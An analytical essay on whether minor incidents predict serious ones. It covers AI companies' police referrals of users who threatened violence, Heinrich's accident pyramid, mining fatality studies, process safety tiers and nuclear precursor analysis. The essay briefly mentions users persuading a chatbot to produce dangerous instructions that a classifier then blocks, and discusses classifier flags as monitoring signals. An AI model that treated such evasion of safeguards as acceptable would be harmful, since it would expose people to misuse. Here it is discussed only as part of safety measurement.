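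The result for referrals depends heavily on how often police contact prevents an attack. If it worked one time in five instead of one in 20, the benefit would rise to 200,000 units and the referral threshold would fall to about 1%, so the company should refer the whole reviewed group. People who disagree about referrals may therefore agree about how dangerous the users are but not about what the police can do. Tumbler Ridge could support either side. Police already knew of the shooter, and a report from OpenAI might have led them to take her much more seriously. But they had also visited her home before, and the attack still happened.

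When a company lowers its threshold for referrals, the average for the whole referred group can be misleading. Suppose strict criteria selected 5 of the 15 attackers in the reviewed group and 50 of the 1,000 others, so that about 9% of referrals concerned an attacker. Referring the whole group under looser criteria would add 10 attackers and 950 harmless people, so only about 1% of the additional referrals would concern an attacker. That 1% is the relevant figure for judging the looser criteria, because the company would have referred the first 55 people anyway.

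### The objection from privacy

In the invented example, finding 15 attackers means giving the police the private conversations of about 1,000 people who would never have attacked anyone. Some would be teenagers showing off or people frightened by their own thoughts. Police who arrive expecting an armed attacker can endanger the person who opens the door.

Referrals can have serious consequences for users. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) describes a Brazilian farmer accused of spending two months discussing with ChatGPT how he would kill his eight-year-old son and attack the police. OpenAI gave information to the FBI, which passed it to Brazil. The man spent 54 days in detention and was then released with an electronic bracelet. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI handed over only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies.

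Anthropic has also made referrals, two of which Brinsa (2026) describes in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*. In August 2026, a user told Claude he had bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive as his target. He later told a newspaper he had been joking, and as of early September police had not arrested him. Six weeks after that conversation, a woman in Florida told Claude she would shoot up a sheriff's office, and the next night she told it she had a new gun. Deputies arrested her, and prosecutors charged her with a felony. According to the sheriff, she said she used Claude as a diary.

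Either explanation could be true or false, and most people would want someone to check on a user who wrote such things. Brinsa objects that nobody outside Anthropic can see who made the decision, how quickly or against what threshold, though he does not argue that the company should have kept quiet. A user who doesn't know the threshold can't know what is safe to write, and may avoid the subject altogether.

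This last harm is hard to fit into the rule because C covers the harm to people the company wrongly reports, but a referral policy also affects people it never reports. Someone who might have told ChatGPT about violent thoughts and accepted its suggestion to see a doctor may decide not to mention them. If enough people do that, a lower referral threshold could leave more dangerous people without help.

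The company may also have the wrong incentives. If it fails to report an attacker, it can face dozens of lawsuits and a public scandal. If it reports a harmless person, that person suffers most of the harm. A company that looks after its own interests would therefore report too many people, even if it applied the rule correctly to its own gains and losses. Some critics would reject the calculation altogether, because they think a small chance of preventing harm doesn't override people's right to private conversations.

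Supporters of a lower threshold reply that the victims had rights too. John Rice, the lead Canadian lawyer for the Tumbler Ridge families, called the attack "specific, predictable, and preventable", according to Unpublished's *Seven Tumbler Ridge families file lawsuit against OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026). Supporters can also point out that OpenAI's staff have already read a conversation by the time they discuss referring it to the police, so withholding it keeps it private only from the police.

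Another argument for referral is that the police may know things the company does not. Suppose police records would multiply the odds of an attack by 20 for someone with a history like the Tumbler Ridge shooter's, and that this information is independent of the chats. A person from the reviewed group with such a history would then have about a 23% chance of attacking, up from 1.5%. A company can't check police records itself, so if it waits until its own evidence is strong, it may refer the person too late.

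This argument is fairly persuasive for the few cases that a trained reviewer has found serious enough for a ban, but much weaker for flags that no one has reviewed. For someone flagged only by the automated system, the same police record would raise the chance of an attack from 0.03% to about 0.6%, and the police would have to look up 100,000 people to find those with a record. Police could also make the first check without a home visit, which would reduce the harm from a mistake, but the check would still put many harmless people's names and private words into police files.

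### What 200 referrals can tell us

OpenAI says it made more than 200 police referrals in the third quarter of 2026. It also says its referrals are "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots", and to support this it linked to news reports about the Brazilian case and a cyberstalking case in Florida.

Two examples can't show how often the referrals were right. Rijo notes that OpenAI did not say which countries or agencies received them, how many concerned threats to specific people, or how many led to arrests or charges. It also gave no figures for earlier quarters or for the number of users or conversations the referrals came from.

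Without those figures, the total could reflect very different levels of accuracy. At 200 a quarter, OpenAI would make 800 referrals a year. If 1.5% of them concerned someone who would otherwise have attacked, that would be 12 people, and at 10% it would be 80. Even the number of arrests would not establish the accuracy, because someone arrested for making a threat may never have meant to carry it out.

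Comparing referrals with those from earlier quarters would help only if OpenAI also explained how its criteria had changed. More referrals could mean that more users were planning violence, reviewers were applying looser criteria, or ChatGPT had more users. OpenAI's planned Community Safety Report will cover July to December 2026, with updates every six months, but Rijo points out that the company has not committed to publishing referrals by country or the number of bans.

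OpenAI reports suspected child sexual exploitation roughly 300 times as often as it refers users to police for violence. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearinghouse for such cases, between January and June 2026, or about 63,000 a quarter.

The difference is weak evidence of how common the two problems are, because the legal duties and the evidence both differ. US law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material once they know about it. No equivalent general duty covers violent conversations, and OpenAI is arguing in court that it had no duty to warn in this case. An abusive image is illegal in itself, and software can often match it to a file that investigators have already identified, so a reviewer can report it without predicting what the user will do next. A reviewer who reads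 a conversation about a shooting usually has to make that prediction.

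## Do minor accidents predict fatal ones?

The accident pyramid comes from Herbert William Heinrich, who worked for the Travelers Insurance Company. In his 1931 book *Industrial Accident Prevention*, he estimated that of every 330 accidents, 300 injure nobody, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. He thought the minor injuries held the "most valuable clues to accident causes". Many safety managers have since taken the pyramid to mean that preventing small accidents will prevent deaths.

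According to Manuele's *Reviewing Heinrich* (2011), Heinrich's "major injury" covered any injury reported to an insurer or a state compensation commissioner, while a minor injury needed only first aid. Most major injuries were not deaths or even fractures. Manuele, a safety consultant and persistent critic of the pyramid, describes a safety director who thought his company's one death and 30 lost-time injuries in a year confirmed Heinrich's ratio, but all 31 were major injuries by Heinrich's definition.

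### Where the ratios came from

Nobody can check Heinrich's figures because his original data are lost. Even Dan Petersen, who co-wrote the fifth edition of Heinrich's book, told Manuele that he had to rely on the earlier editions.

Two years before the book came out, Heinrich complained in *Relation of Accident Statistics to Industrial Accident Prevention* that insurers' "cause" codes did not record causes. If a worker removed the guard from a lathe against instructions and the gears injured him, the code recorded the lathe and the gears but not the disobeyed instruction. Heinrich still based his best-known claim about causes, that unsafe acts account for 88% of accidents, on 12,000 insurance claims and 63,000 records from plant owners. He blamed each accident on a person or a machine, never both.

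Heinrich attributed the 300-29-1 ratio to a separate study, not to those 75,000 cases. Until 1959, he described it only as a "most interesting and absorbing study". The fourth edition, published that year, said it covered "over 5,000 cases". Manuele doubts that this database ever existed, because about 4,500 of the cases would, by his calculation, have involved no injury, and companies rarely kept files on such events.

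Heinrich also changed his description of the 330 accidents without explaining why. In the first edition he wrote that they all had the same cause, in the second that they were "similar", and in the third that they were of the same kind and involved the same person. Manuele asks how this could apply to a builder who steps backwards through an unguarded opening on the tenth floor. Heinrich's ratio would give the builder ten chances in eleven of escaping unhurt.

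Frank Bird, another American safety specialist, later produced two more ratios from much larger collections of accidents. Germain and Clark (2007) describe his seven-year study of 90,000 incidents at Lukens Steel, where he was director of safety, and a later study of 1,753,498 accidents reported by 297 companies in 21 industrial groups. *Pyramid Power* (Rebbitt, 2014) compares Bird's second ratio with others, including one Fletcher calculated in 1972 from 50 plants owned by one multinational.

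| Study | Serious injuries | Minor injuries | Events without injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heinrich, 1931 | 1 | 29 | 300 |
| Bird, Lukens Steel, 1959–65 | 1 | 100 | 500 with property damage |
| Bird, 297 companies | 1 | 10 | 30 with property damage, 600 without |
| Fletcher, 1972 | 1 | 19 | 175 |

Bird found 100 minor injuries for each serious one in his first study and 10 in his second. Some of the difference may be because the first study counted "disabling" injuries and the second counted "major" ones. But a ratio that changes tenfold with the definition of a serious injury or the choice of companies can't be a general law.

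### Three claims in one pyramid

People who argue about the pyramid are often arguing about different claims. One is that the ratio of minor to serious accidents is stable, so a manager can estimate how many serious accidents to expect by counting the minor ones. Another, the common-cause hypothesis, is that minor and serious accidents have the same causes. People then infer that a company that halves its minor accidents will also roughly halve its deaths.

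The ratio of minor injuries to deaths can stay the same every year even if most of the minor injuries have different causes from the deaths. Suppose a factory has 600 minor hand injuries a year from tools that could never kill anyone. Vehicle collisions cause another 30 minor injuries and one death a year. The ratio is then 630 minor injuries to one death every year.

Buying safer tools that prevent 90% of the hand injuries would cut the factory's minor injuries by 86%, but just as many people would die. Separating vehicles from pedestrians would cut minor injuries by less than 5%, but it might prevent the death. The ratio of minor injuries to deaths, which had been stable, would change once the factory acted on it. An AI company could make the same mistake by training its chatbot to steer novelists away from questions about poisons, which would remove a lot of flags without stopping a poisoner.

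Even a true ratio would not guarantee a warning, because the serious injury can come first, as it did for Manuele's builder. Heinrich wrote that a careless act occurs about 300 times "before" it causes a serious injury. If each accident independently has a 1 in 330 chance of causing a major injury, the chance of at least one major injury in the first 100 accidents is 1 − (329/330)¹⁰⁰, or about 26%. The chance of none in all 330 is about 37%.

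### The case against the pyramid

The ratio varies with the kind of work. According to figures Rebbitt gives from the British regulator HSE, oil production had 126 events without injury for each injury serious enough to report to the authorities, while a hospital had 195 and construction had 3,569. The ratio also changes over time. In British labour force surveys, the number of less serious injuries for each major one rose from about 12 in 1990 to 20 in 1995–96.

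Rebbitt still thinks the idea is useful. He recommends that a company calculate ratios from its own records and investigate when they move outside their normal range. This doesn't require assuming that its ratios match any other company's, or that minor accidents cause major ones. It does require enough data, and he suggests that most companies with 500 or more employees have enough for basic analysis.

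The inference that deaths fall in proportion to less serious injuries has the least support. Manuele (2008), in *Serious Injuries & Fatalities*, used American labour statistics to compare trends in the two. Between 2001 and 2006, the rate of injuries that led to lost days, a job change or restricted duties fell from 2.9 to 2.3, or about 21%. The death rate fell from 4.3 to 3.9 per 100,000 workers, or about 9%, with most of that drop in the first year. From 2002 to 2006, the number of deaths rose by 3.2%.

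Insurance claims followed a similar pattern. Between 1999 and 2003, claims under $2,000 fell by 34%, while those over $50,000 fell by only 7%. These figures are strong evidence against strict proportionality between minor and serious injuries nationally, but weaker evidence about any one workplace, because jobs moved between industries during those years and the reporting of small injuries may have changed.

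Manuele also argues that serious accidents have different causes from minor ones. After reading more than 1,200 investigation reports, he concluded that many deaths and serious injuries happen during non-routine work, when normal operations have broken down, or near sources of high energy. In some of the companies whose records he cites, deviations from normal operations triggered 35% of serious injuries and deaths. A company that studies only its routine cuts and sprains would learn little about these events.

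This evidence is also limited by the quality of the investigations Manuele read, which he calls "abysmal" on average. Many investigators stopped as soon as they had identified a worker's mistake. Reports too poor to support Heinrich's theory of causes are weak evidence for a rival theory too. Manuele makes an exception for frequent accidents that involve a high-energy source, such as a forklift truck or an electrical contact, which he thinks may predict serious ones. High-hazard industries use methods based on a similar idea to choose near misses.

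Rebbitt points out that nobody has been able to verify or refute Heinrich's original findings without his data. Busch (2019) searched widely for Heinrich's writings for a master's thesis, *Heinrich's Local Rationality*, and found that some modern critics attribute claims to him that his texts do not support. This is a fair defence of Heinrich, but it doesn't supply the missing evidence for his ratio.

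### Texas City and Deepwater Horizon

On March 23, 2005, an explosion and fire at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured 180. The disaster is a standard example of the difference between personal safety, which concerns accidents such as slips and falls, and process safety, which concerns leaks, fires and explosions. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) treats the choice of process safety measurements as a key issue.

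The Board's chair, Carolyn Merritt, said BP had judged its safety by injuries to individuals, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*. *Lagging or leading?* (Yorio, Haas and colleagues, 2020) quotes the Board's conclusion that rates of such injuries "do not effectively predict a facility's risk for a catastrophic event". EHS Today's *CSB* (2007) reports that the Board also criticized federal inspectors for focusing on workplaces with high injury rates. The inspectors had carried out only one planned process safety inspection at the refinery, in 1998.

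The Texas City refinery had had other fatal accidents since 1985, and the Board found that signs of a possible disaster had been present for several years before the explosion. BP had cut budgets while much of the equipment was in disrepair. A count of equipment failures might have revealed this, but a count of minor injuries such as sprained ankles would not have.

Five years later, the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers. ISHN's *Accidents just happen* lists it among several 2010 disasters that show how executives who rely on injury rates can feel "ambushed" by a catastrophe. BP's investigators blamed a combination of mechanical failures, human judgements, engineering design and how teams worked together.

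Two disasters can show that low injury rates do not guarantee safety, but not how often sites with low rates have disasters. To estimate that, we would also need to know about the refineries and rigs with low injury rates that never exploded. The Tumbler Ridge flag has the same limitation, since we would need to know about similar flags that were not followed by harm.

### What the mining data show

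American mines provide much better evidence because the law requires them to report certain near misses as well as injuries, and each mine has a permanent identification number. Researchers at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health used these records to see whether a mine's smaller accidents in one year helped predict a death there the next.

Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, followed 27,446 mines from 2000 to 2012. They recorded 668 cases in which a mine had at least one death during a year, or roughly one for every 320 years of mine operation. They counted several deaths at a mine in the same year as one case so that a single disaster, such as the Upper Big Branch explosion that killed 29 miners in 2010, did not dominate the results.

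Mines that had a death averaged 5.48 injuries with lost or restricted workdays in the previous year, compared with 0.53 at other mines. But bigger mines have more workers, and so more injuries and deaths. When Yorio and Moore divided the injuries by hours worked, the difference shrank from about tenfold to about twofold. The difference in near misses shrank less, from about fifteenfold to about sevenfold.

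They then used logistic regression, which estimates an odds ratio for each predictor. An odds ratio of 1.10 means that each additional injury multiplies the odds of a fatal year by 1.10. Because fatal years are rare, the probability rises by almost the same factor.

Yorio and colleagues carried out a similar study of 24,910 mines from 2006 to 2017, with 413 fatal years.

| Each additional event in the previous year | 2000–2012, no adjustment | 2000–2012, adjusted for hours and the other event types | 2006–2017, adjusted for hours |
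|---|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.63 | 1.37 | Not significant |
| Injury with lost or restricted days | 1.10 | 1.01 (not significant) | 1.02 |
| Other reportable injury | 1.19 | 1.01 (not significant) | 1.04 |
| Near miss | 1.08 | 1.02 | 1.03 |

Before adjustment, a disabling injury appears to multiply the odds of a fatal year by more than six, but most of that increase disappears once the model includes hours worked and the other types of event. In the adjusted model, a mine with 2.7 times as many hours as another had about 2.2 times the odds of a fatal year. Moore, Yorio and colleagues (2020) treat the unadjusted and adjusted figures as upper and lower bounds in *Heinrich Revisited*, which presents the 2000–2012 results again for a mining audience.

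The adjusted figures are more useful for forecasting because a mine's owner already knows how many hours its employees work. The mine's accident record adds only a little to that information. For a mine with average risk, one disabling injury would raise the estimated chance of a fatal accident the following year from about 0.31% to about 0.43%, and ten additional near misses would raise it to about 0.38%. In either case, the mine would almost certainly have no deaths that year.

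Yorio and Moore calculated from the unadjusted results that about 83 near misses had the same effect as one disabling injury. That seems to be a mistake, because odds ratios multiply. If each near miss multiplies the odds by 1.08, it takes about 25 of them to reach the 6.63 for one disabling injury. The adjusted figures give about 16. The number depends so much on the model that it would be unwise to base a new accident pyramid on it.

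The results also depend on how researchers define severity. In the unadjusted figures, injuries without lost days were a stronger predictor of fatal accidents than injuries with lost days, the opposite of what the pyramid model implies. Yorio and Moore found a more regular pattern when they totaled the days of lost or restricted work at each mine. After adjustment for hours, mines that lost more than 100 days had 2.69 times the odds of a fatal year compared with mines that lost none. The odds ratio was 1.75 for mines that lost 17 to 100 days, and there was no significant difference for those that lost 1 to 16 days.

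This looks more like Heinrich's theory, but the researchers chose these categories after trying various groupings and a number of models, so the pattern may be partly a product of that search. A test on mines or years that weren't used to choose the categories would be more convincing.

Disabling injuries were significant in the earlier study but not in the later one, while the two less serious types of injury were significant only in the later one. Yorio and colleagues point to the different periods and samples to explain this. The models also differed, since the earlier one included all four types of event together and the later ones tested each type separately. Only near misses were significant in every version, but the two studies overlap for seven years, so they don't confirm this result independently.

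The near misses in these studies were much more serious than the trivial events at the base of the usual pyramid. Mines must report events such as explosions, hoist failures and fires that burn for more than 30 minutes, even if nobody is hurt. About three-quarters of the near misses in the earlier study were unplanned falls of rock from the roof or face of the mine, any of which could have killed someone standing underneath. The mining results therefore support tracking dangerous events that happened to hurt nobody much more strongly than they support tracking every small deviation.

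### Do minor and fatal accidents have the same causes?

Moore and colleagues compared the types of accident at each level of severity, and the differences were striking.

| Type of accident | Deaths | Disabling injuries | Injuries with lost or restricted days | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powered vehicles and conveyors ("powered haulage") | 29% | 15% | 10% | 0.4% |
| Machinery | 19% | 24% | 11% | Not in top ten |
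| Roof falls | 9% | 2% | 3% | 73% |
| Handling materials | Not in top ten | 46% | 34% | Not in top ten |

Handling materials caused almost half of the disabling injuries but was not among the ten most common causes of death. A mine that used its injury data to decide how to prevent deaths would have put a lot of effort into the wrong hazard.

These categories can't show whether minor and fatal accidents share causes, though, for the reason Heinrich gave in 1929. A category like "machinery" identifies what hurt the worker but not why. Tired workers or a manager who ignores broken equipment might cause both a crushed hand and a fatal vehicle collision, but the table would put the two accidents in different rows.

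Other research has produced mixed results. Yorio and Moore cite one study that found different causes for accidents of different severity and another, of British railways, that found consistent causes. Bellamy's study of 23,000 serious reportable incidents, as summarised by Yorio and colleagues, may be the most useful. It found that frequent, less severe incidents helped explain the causes of severe ones, but only within the same category of hazard. For example, minor falls from ladders may help explain fatal ones, but not refinery explosions. The same pattern may not hold for AI misuse, because misuse is deliberate and most accidents are not.

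### How both sides can be right

Suppose half of all mines are well run and half are badly run, and all are the same size. A well-run mine has a 0.1% chance of a death each year and a badly run mine has a 0.5% chance. In a given year, 20% of the well-run mines and 80% of the badly run ones have many minor injuries.

Suppose half of mines are badly run and have a 0.5% chance of a death, while the rest have a 0.1% chance. An inspector who knows nothing else about a mine should put its chance of a death at 0.3%. If the mine has had many minor injuries, there is an 80% chance that it is badly run, so the chance of a death rises to 0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 0.1%, or 0.42%. If it has had few, there is a 20% chance that it is badly run, and the chance of a death falls to 0.18%. The minor injuries help predict a death because they indicate how the mine is run, even though none of them leads to a death.

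Now suppose every mine gives its workers better gloves, and most of the minor injuries stop. The chance of a death is still 0.5% at the badly run mines and 0.1% at the well-run ones, but the inspector has lost the best clue about which mines are badly run.

Minor accidents can therefore help predict deaths without causing them and without any fixed ratio between the two. Manuele is right that reducing minor accidents need not reduce deaths in proportion, and the mining researchers are also right that minor accidents carry information about the risk of death. In this example, the mine's management is a cause of both minor accidents and deaths. This weak version of the common-cause hypothesis doesn't require a minor injury and a death to involve the same machine or mistake.

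The mining researchers go further than their results allow when they say what would happen if mines had fewer minor accidents. Yorio and Moore expect deaths to decline by "an unknown proportion", and Moore and colleagues suggest that efforts to prevent small accidents could improve a mine's whole safety culture. That is plausible, but Yorio and colleagues warn that prediction does not establish causation. The studies observed mines without changing anything in them, so they can't distinguish a mine that had fewer minor accidents because it improved its management from one that had fewer because it bought gloves.

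The models also combine differences between mines with changes at the same mine over time, which limits what we can conclude from them. If some mines were always dangerous and others always safe, we could identify the dangerous ones from their accident counts but couldn't predict when any of them was about to get worse. An inspector could use the counts to decide which mine to visit, but they might be no use to a manager watching one mine for early warning. The same distinction applies to using flags to compare accounts and using them to watch a trend.

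Neither study reports how accurately its model forecasts deaths at mines or in years outside the data used to build it. A model can have a statistically significant odds ratio and still forecast very poorly, especially when the outcome is this rare.

### Reporting bias at the base of the pyramid

A company may not learn of a near miss unless the workers involved report it, whereas a death is hard to hide. The number of events at the base of the pyramid therefore depends on how often workers report them as well as how often they happen. Rebbitt reproduces a 2003 pyramid from a ConocoPhillips marine study, with 300,000 risky behaviours at the bottom and one death at the top. Its two lowest levels, which contain almost all of the events, are estimates.

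Changes in reporting can create a false trend. If workers report 80% of minor injuries one year and 57% a few years later, recorded injuries fall by about 29% even though just as many people are hurt. Deaths stay the same, so the company seems to have prevented minor accidents without preventing fatal ones. Rebbitt cites some researchers who blame poor reporting for injury rates falling faster than death rates. If they are right, Manuele's statistical argument is weaker. It is unclear how much of the national decline in injury rates poor reporting explains.

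Differences in reporting between sites can reverse the apparent relationship. If a safe site has 100 near misses and reports 80, while a dangerous site has 300 and reports 30, the safe site looks almost three times as bad. Something like this may explain results from other industries that conflict with the mining studies. Yorio and colleagues describe research on commercial aviation that linked more reported incidents to fewer deaths, and a comparison of US states that found those with low rates of non-fatal injury tended to have high death rates. In construction, efforts to bring already low injury numbers close to zero were associated with a greater likelihood of deaths. One explanation is that pressure to show good numbers encourages people to hide risks.

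Moore and colleagues expect underreporting in mining to affect mainly the less severe events. They suggest that some mines with few reported injuries may also have better safety cultures, so the bias may not always be in the same direction.

Yorio and colleagues found that in the year after a fatal event, a mine was likely to report 67% more near misses, after adjustment for hours worked, but no type of injury changed significantly. If the mine had become more dangerous, injuries would probably have risen too. The likelier explanation is that people had started to notice and report events they would previously have ignored. A manager might therefore mistake an effect of the last death for a warning of another.

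Companies can check for underreporting by comparing reports with events that are harder to hide. Rebbitt recommends tracking the ratio of near-miss and hazard reports to injuries and property damage at each site. If a site has several injuries and no near-miss reports, its workers have probably stopped reporting.

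## How do high-hazard industries choose which near misses to count?

Many companies that do dangerous work now single out the minor events that could easily have killed someone, even if nobody was hurt. A company can learn much more about how someone might die from a two-ton crane load that lands beside a worker without hurting anyone than from a dropped wrench that injures a worker's foot. Industries choose these events in several ways, from a short checklist used on building sites to a calculation of how close a nuclear reactor came to disaster.

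### Precursors of serious injuries

According to the Campbell Institute's *Serious Injury and Fatality Prevention* (2022), researchers began looking for the specific precursors of serious injuries and deaths because workplace deaths were falling more slowly than injuries.

The National Safety Council's *New Campbell Institute Research Guides Employers on How to Prevent Serious Injuries* reports that the institute's members define a precursor as a high-risk situation in which a control is broken, missing or ignored. Work at height therefore counts only if there is a problem with a control, such as a broken harness. A company that counted all work at height would mostly be measuring how much of that work it did. Similarly, if an AI company counted every question about toxins, most of the count would come from students and toxicologists.

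The Construction Safety Research Alliance, a group at the University of Colorado Boulder that works with construction and utility companies, has tried to make both halves of this definition measurable. Its researchers call a hazard "high-energy" if it involves more than 1,500 joules, roughly the energy of a 100 kg load dropped from 1.5 meters. A "direct control" must target that energy, reduce it enough that a serious injury is no longer the most likely result, and still work if someone makes an unrelated mistake. A guard rail or a fall-arrest harness can qualify, but a warning sign can't because it only works if people notice and obey it.

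In 2023, Oguz Erkal and Hallowell combined the two ideas in the high-energy control assessment. An observer watches a crew, lists the high-energy hazards, and calculates the share that have a direct control. If a crew faces five such hazards and has direct controls for three, it scores 60%. The score can fall without an injury or a near miss, which matters because injury rates can take millions of hours of work, and sometimes hundreds of millions, to become statistically stable.

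Bayona, Hallowell and colleagues, in *Balanced approach to serious injury and fatality prevention* (2026), tested whether this score is related to later injuries. Trained observers at 31 utility and construction companies in the United States and Canada carried out 560 control assessments over three months in 2024. They also scored 439 pre-job safety briefings on a checklist of 15 items, such as whether the crew discussed a control for each hazard. The researchers compared the average scores with each company's injuries in the 18 months before the observations and the four months after.

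Each additional percentage point on the control score was associated with about 3% fewer serious injuries and deaths over the following four months, after adjustment for hours worked. This compounds, so a score ten points higher would correspond to about 26% fewer. The score had no significant relationship with the overall rate of recordable injuries in the researchers' linear models, so a company that judged it by that rate could have discarded a useful measure.

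Better briefings were associated with more serious injuries and deaths, about 7% more for each percentage point of improvement. Bayona and colleagues suggest that companies with more formal briefings may report serious injuries more consistently. That is possible, but they needed this explanation only after the result was the opposite of what was expected. Better briefings were also associated with better controls, so a manager could reasonably have expected fewer serious injuries.

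The result for controls is promising but fragile. The companies recorded 106 serious injuries and deaths over the 22 months, so the four-month follow-up probably contained only about 20. The researchers tested each of their two measures against six types of injury, and with twelve tests, a result could have been significant by chance. The companies were volunteers rather than a random sample, and the researchers couldn't tell whether controls prevented injuries or whether well-run companies had both more controls and fewer injuries. Companies with fewer past injuries had better control scores, which fits both explanations.

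A safety survey that seems like a leading indicator can mainly reflect how people responded to past events. *Extending the empirical evidence for process safety climate* (Payne et al., 2023) compared a 2018 survey of more than 700 employees of a Middle Eastern oil and gas company with 12 years of records. Departments that had more process safety events in 2010, 2011 and 2013 had better scores for process safety climate in 2018, perhaps because they had made improvements after those events. General safety climate was not significantly related to the records.

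### The four tiers of process safety

Oil refiners and chemical companies sort events by how close they came to disaster. After the Texas City explosion, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board asked the American Petroleum Institute (API), an oil industry trade association, and the United Steelworkers union to develop national indicators of process safety. API published Recommended Practice 754 in 2010 and its third edition in 2021. API (2024) describes its four tiers.

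| Tier | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Releases with the gravest consequences | A death or an injury with days off work; fire damage above $100,000; an official evacuation of the community |
| 2 | Releases with lesser consequences | A recordable injury; fire damage above $2,500 |
| 3 | Challenges to the barriers that stopped short of Tiers 1 and 2 | A process that exceeds its safe operating limit; a safety system that has to act; a failed inspection of a pipe or tank |
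| 4 | Weaknesses in how the site is managed | Late training; outdated procedures; overdue safety repairs |

A leak that hurts nobody can still belong in Tier 1 if the amount that escapes within an hour exceeds a threshold that depends on the material. API's *Process Safety Performance Indicators for the Refining and Petrochemical Industries* (2010) classifies toxic chemicals by both how poisonous they are and how easily they evaporate. A small leak of a very toxic gas can therefore rank above a large leak of a less toxic substance.

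The tiers fit a chatbot fairly well. If a user persuades the model to write dangerous instructions and a classifier blocks them, that is like a Tier 3 event, because one barrier failed and another had to act. A classifier that is overdue for retraining is like a Tier 4 weakness. Most middling classifier scores would not belong in any tier, because the requests behind them, such as a novelist's question about poisons, don't challenge a barrier.

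The industry draws the tiers as a pyramid and often assumes that the lower ones give warning of the higher ones. *Predict Incidents with Process Safety Performance Indicators*, from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), says that more frequent low-consequence events "might be an indicator" of an imminent worse one. Forest (2012), in *Correlating Process Safety Leading Indicators with Performance*, starts from the premise that leading indicators are predictive "by definition" and so should correlate with incidents. Forest, then a process safety manager at the chemical company Celanese, proposed to look for those correlations statistically. That is the right approach, because a measurement can be called a leading indicator without predicting incidents.

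There is very little public evidence that Tier 3 and Tier 4 indicators predict Tier 1 events. Each company defines its own Tier 3 and Tier 4 indicators, and API considers them too site-specific to compare across the industry. API's annual survey collects only Tier 1 and Tier 2 events, so nobody can use it to test the other two tiers. Researchers could use it to test whether sites with more Tier 2 events later have more Tier 1 events, since it records the site, the date and the hours worked. In 2010, API's committee wrote that it anticipated better safety but that the actual results "can only be determined through its use".

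Some process safety specialists think the search for leading indicators has gone too far. *Why a near miss is never a leading indicator* argues that this search can push companies into measuring obscure things that are of little use for understanding major accidents. The paper instead treats a near miss as an outcome of how well the barriers worked. This is close to the HSE's view that a near miss is a lagging indicator of the barrier that failed.

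A company can learn from that kind of outcome without using it to forecast anything. The International Association of Oil & Gas Producers publishes companies' own accounts of events they class as "high potential", most recently in *Safety performance indicators* (2026). An engineer who reads about a valve that failed in an unexpected way can check the same type of valve at another site, whether or not such failures predict the industry's death rate.

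### Calculating how close a reactor came

On September 24, 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and operators shut the reactor down safely. Eighteen months later, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and part of the core melted. After that accident, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up its Accident Sequence Precursor program to analyze events like the one at Davis-Besse. The NRC estimates that the 1977 event had about a one in 1,000 chance of leading to core damage.

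To get such a number, analysts treat whatever failed as having failed, and then use a model of the plant to calculate the probability that the remaining barriers would fail too. If the event disrupted the reactor's operation, such as a loss of power from the grid, the result is the conditional core damage probability:

probability of core damage, given what actually happened

Suppose a storm cuts off a plant's grid power and one of its two emergency diesel generators fails to start. Core damage now requires three more failures. The other generator has a 3% chance of failing, a steam-driven cooling pump has a 5% chance, and the crew has a 10% chance of not restoring power in time. These numbers are invented, and a real model contains many more paths to core damage. If the failures are independent, the conditional probability is

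0.03 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.00015, or 1.5 in 10,000

If the first generator had started, core damage would also have required it to fail later, which had a 3% chance, so the probability would have been about 4.5 in a million. Losing the generator made core damage 33 times as likely in the same storm. If the first generator failed because of bad fuel that both generators share, the second might have a 20% chance of failing instead of 3%, which would raise the conditional probability to one in 1,000.

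Equipment is often broken for months without being needed. For these cases, the NRC calculates the *increase* in core damage probability over the period. Suppose the same generator was broken for 90 days at a plant that loses grid power about 0.03 times a year. The chance of losing grid power during those 90 days is about 0.0074. Multiplying this by the difference between the two probabilities above gives an increase of about 1.1 in a million. If inspectors had found the fault after 30 days, the increase would have been about 0.4 in a million.

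The NRC's usual cut-off for a precursor is one in a million, so the generator broken for 90 days would count and the one broken for 30 days would not. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* sets two higher levels, "important" at one in 10,000 and "significant" at one in 1,000.

Specialists at the Idaho National Laboratory compare each report from a plant with a list of criteria, such as the failure of a safety system, and discard about 85% of reports before any calculation. Analysts can dismiss others with a simple calculation that uses deliberately pessimistic assumptions. For the rest, they adapt a computer model of the plant to match the event, and consider whether the crew could have repaired the equipment or used something else in its place. A second analyst checks the work, and the plant's operator gets 30 days to comment on any event that exceeds the cut-off.

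Analysts also search up to a year of other reports from the same plant for failures that overlapped. A broken pump or a broken generator may be a small problem on its own, but the danger can be much greater while both are broken. An AI company would have to connect events in the same way, for example when a banned user returns on a new account in the same week that a classifier stops working properly.

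Two events from 2024 sounded serious but did not count as precursors. At Watts Bar in Tennessee, an operator closed the wrong valve and disabled one train of a cooling system while the other was out of service for maintenance. An operator reopened the valve four minutes later, so the added risk was very low. At Waterford in Louisiana, a transformer caught fire and the reactor shut down automatically. Analysts calculated a conditional probability of six in a million. For events that disrupt a reactor, the NRC raises its cut-off above one in a million if the probability for a standard loss of cooling at that plant would exceed that figure, and Waterford's cut-off was 18 in a million.

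Plants submitted 165 reports for 2024, and the first screening removed 141 of them (Hunter, 2025, *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*). Nine of the remaining 24 were precursors, and inspectors found a tenth that no plant had reported. The program identified 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, its lowest total for any ten-year period. There was no statistically significant trend in how often they occurred.

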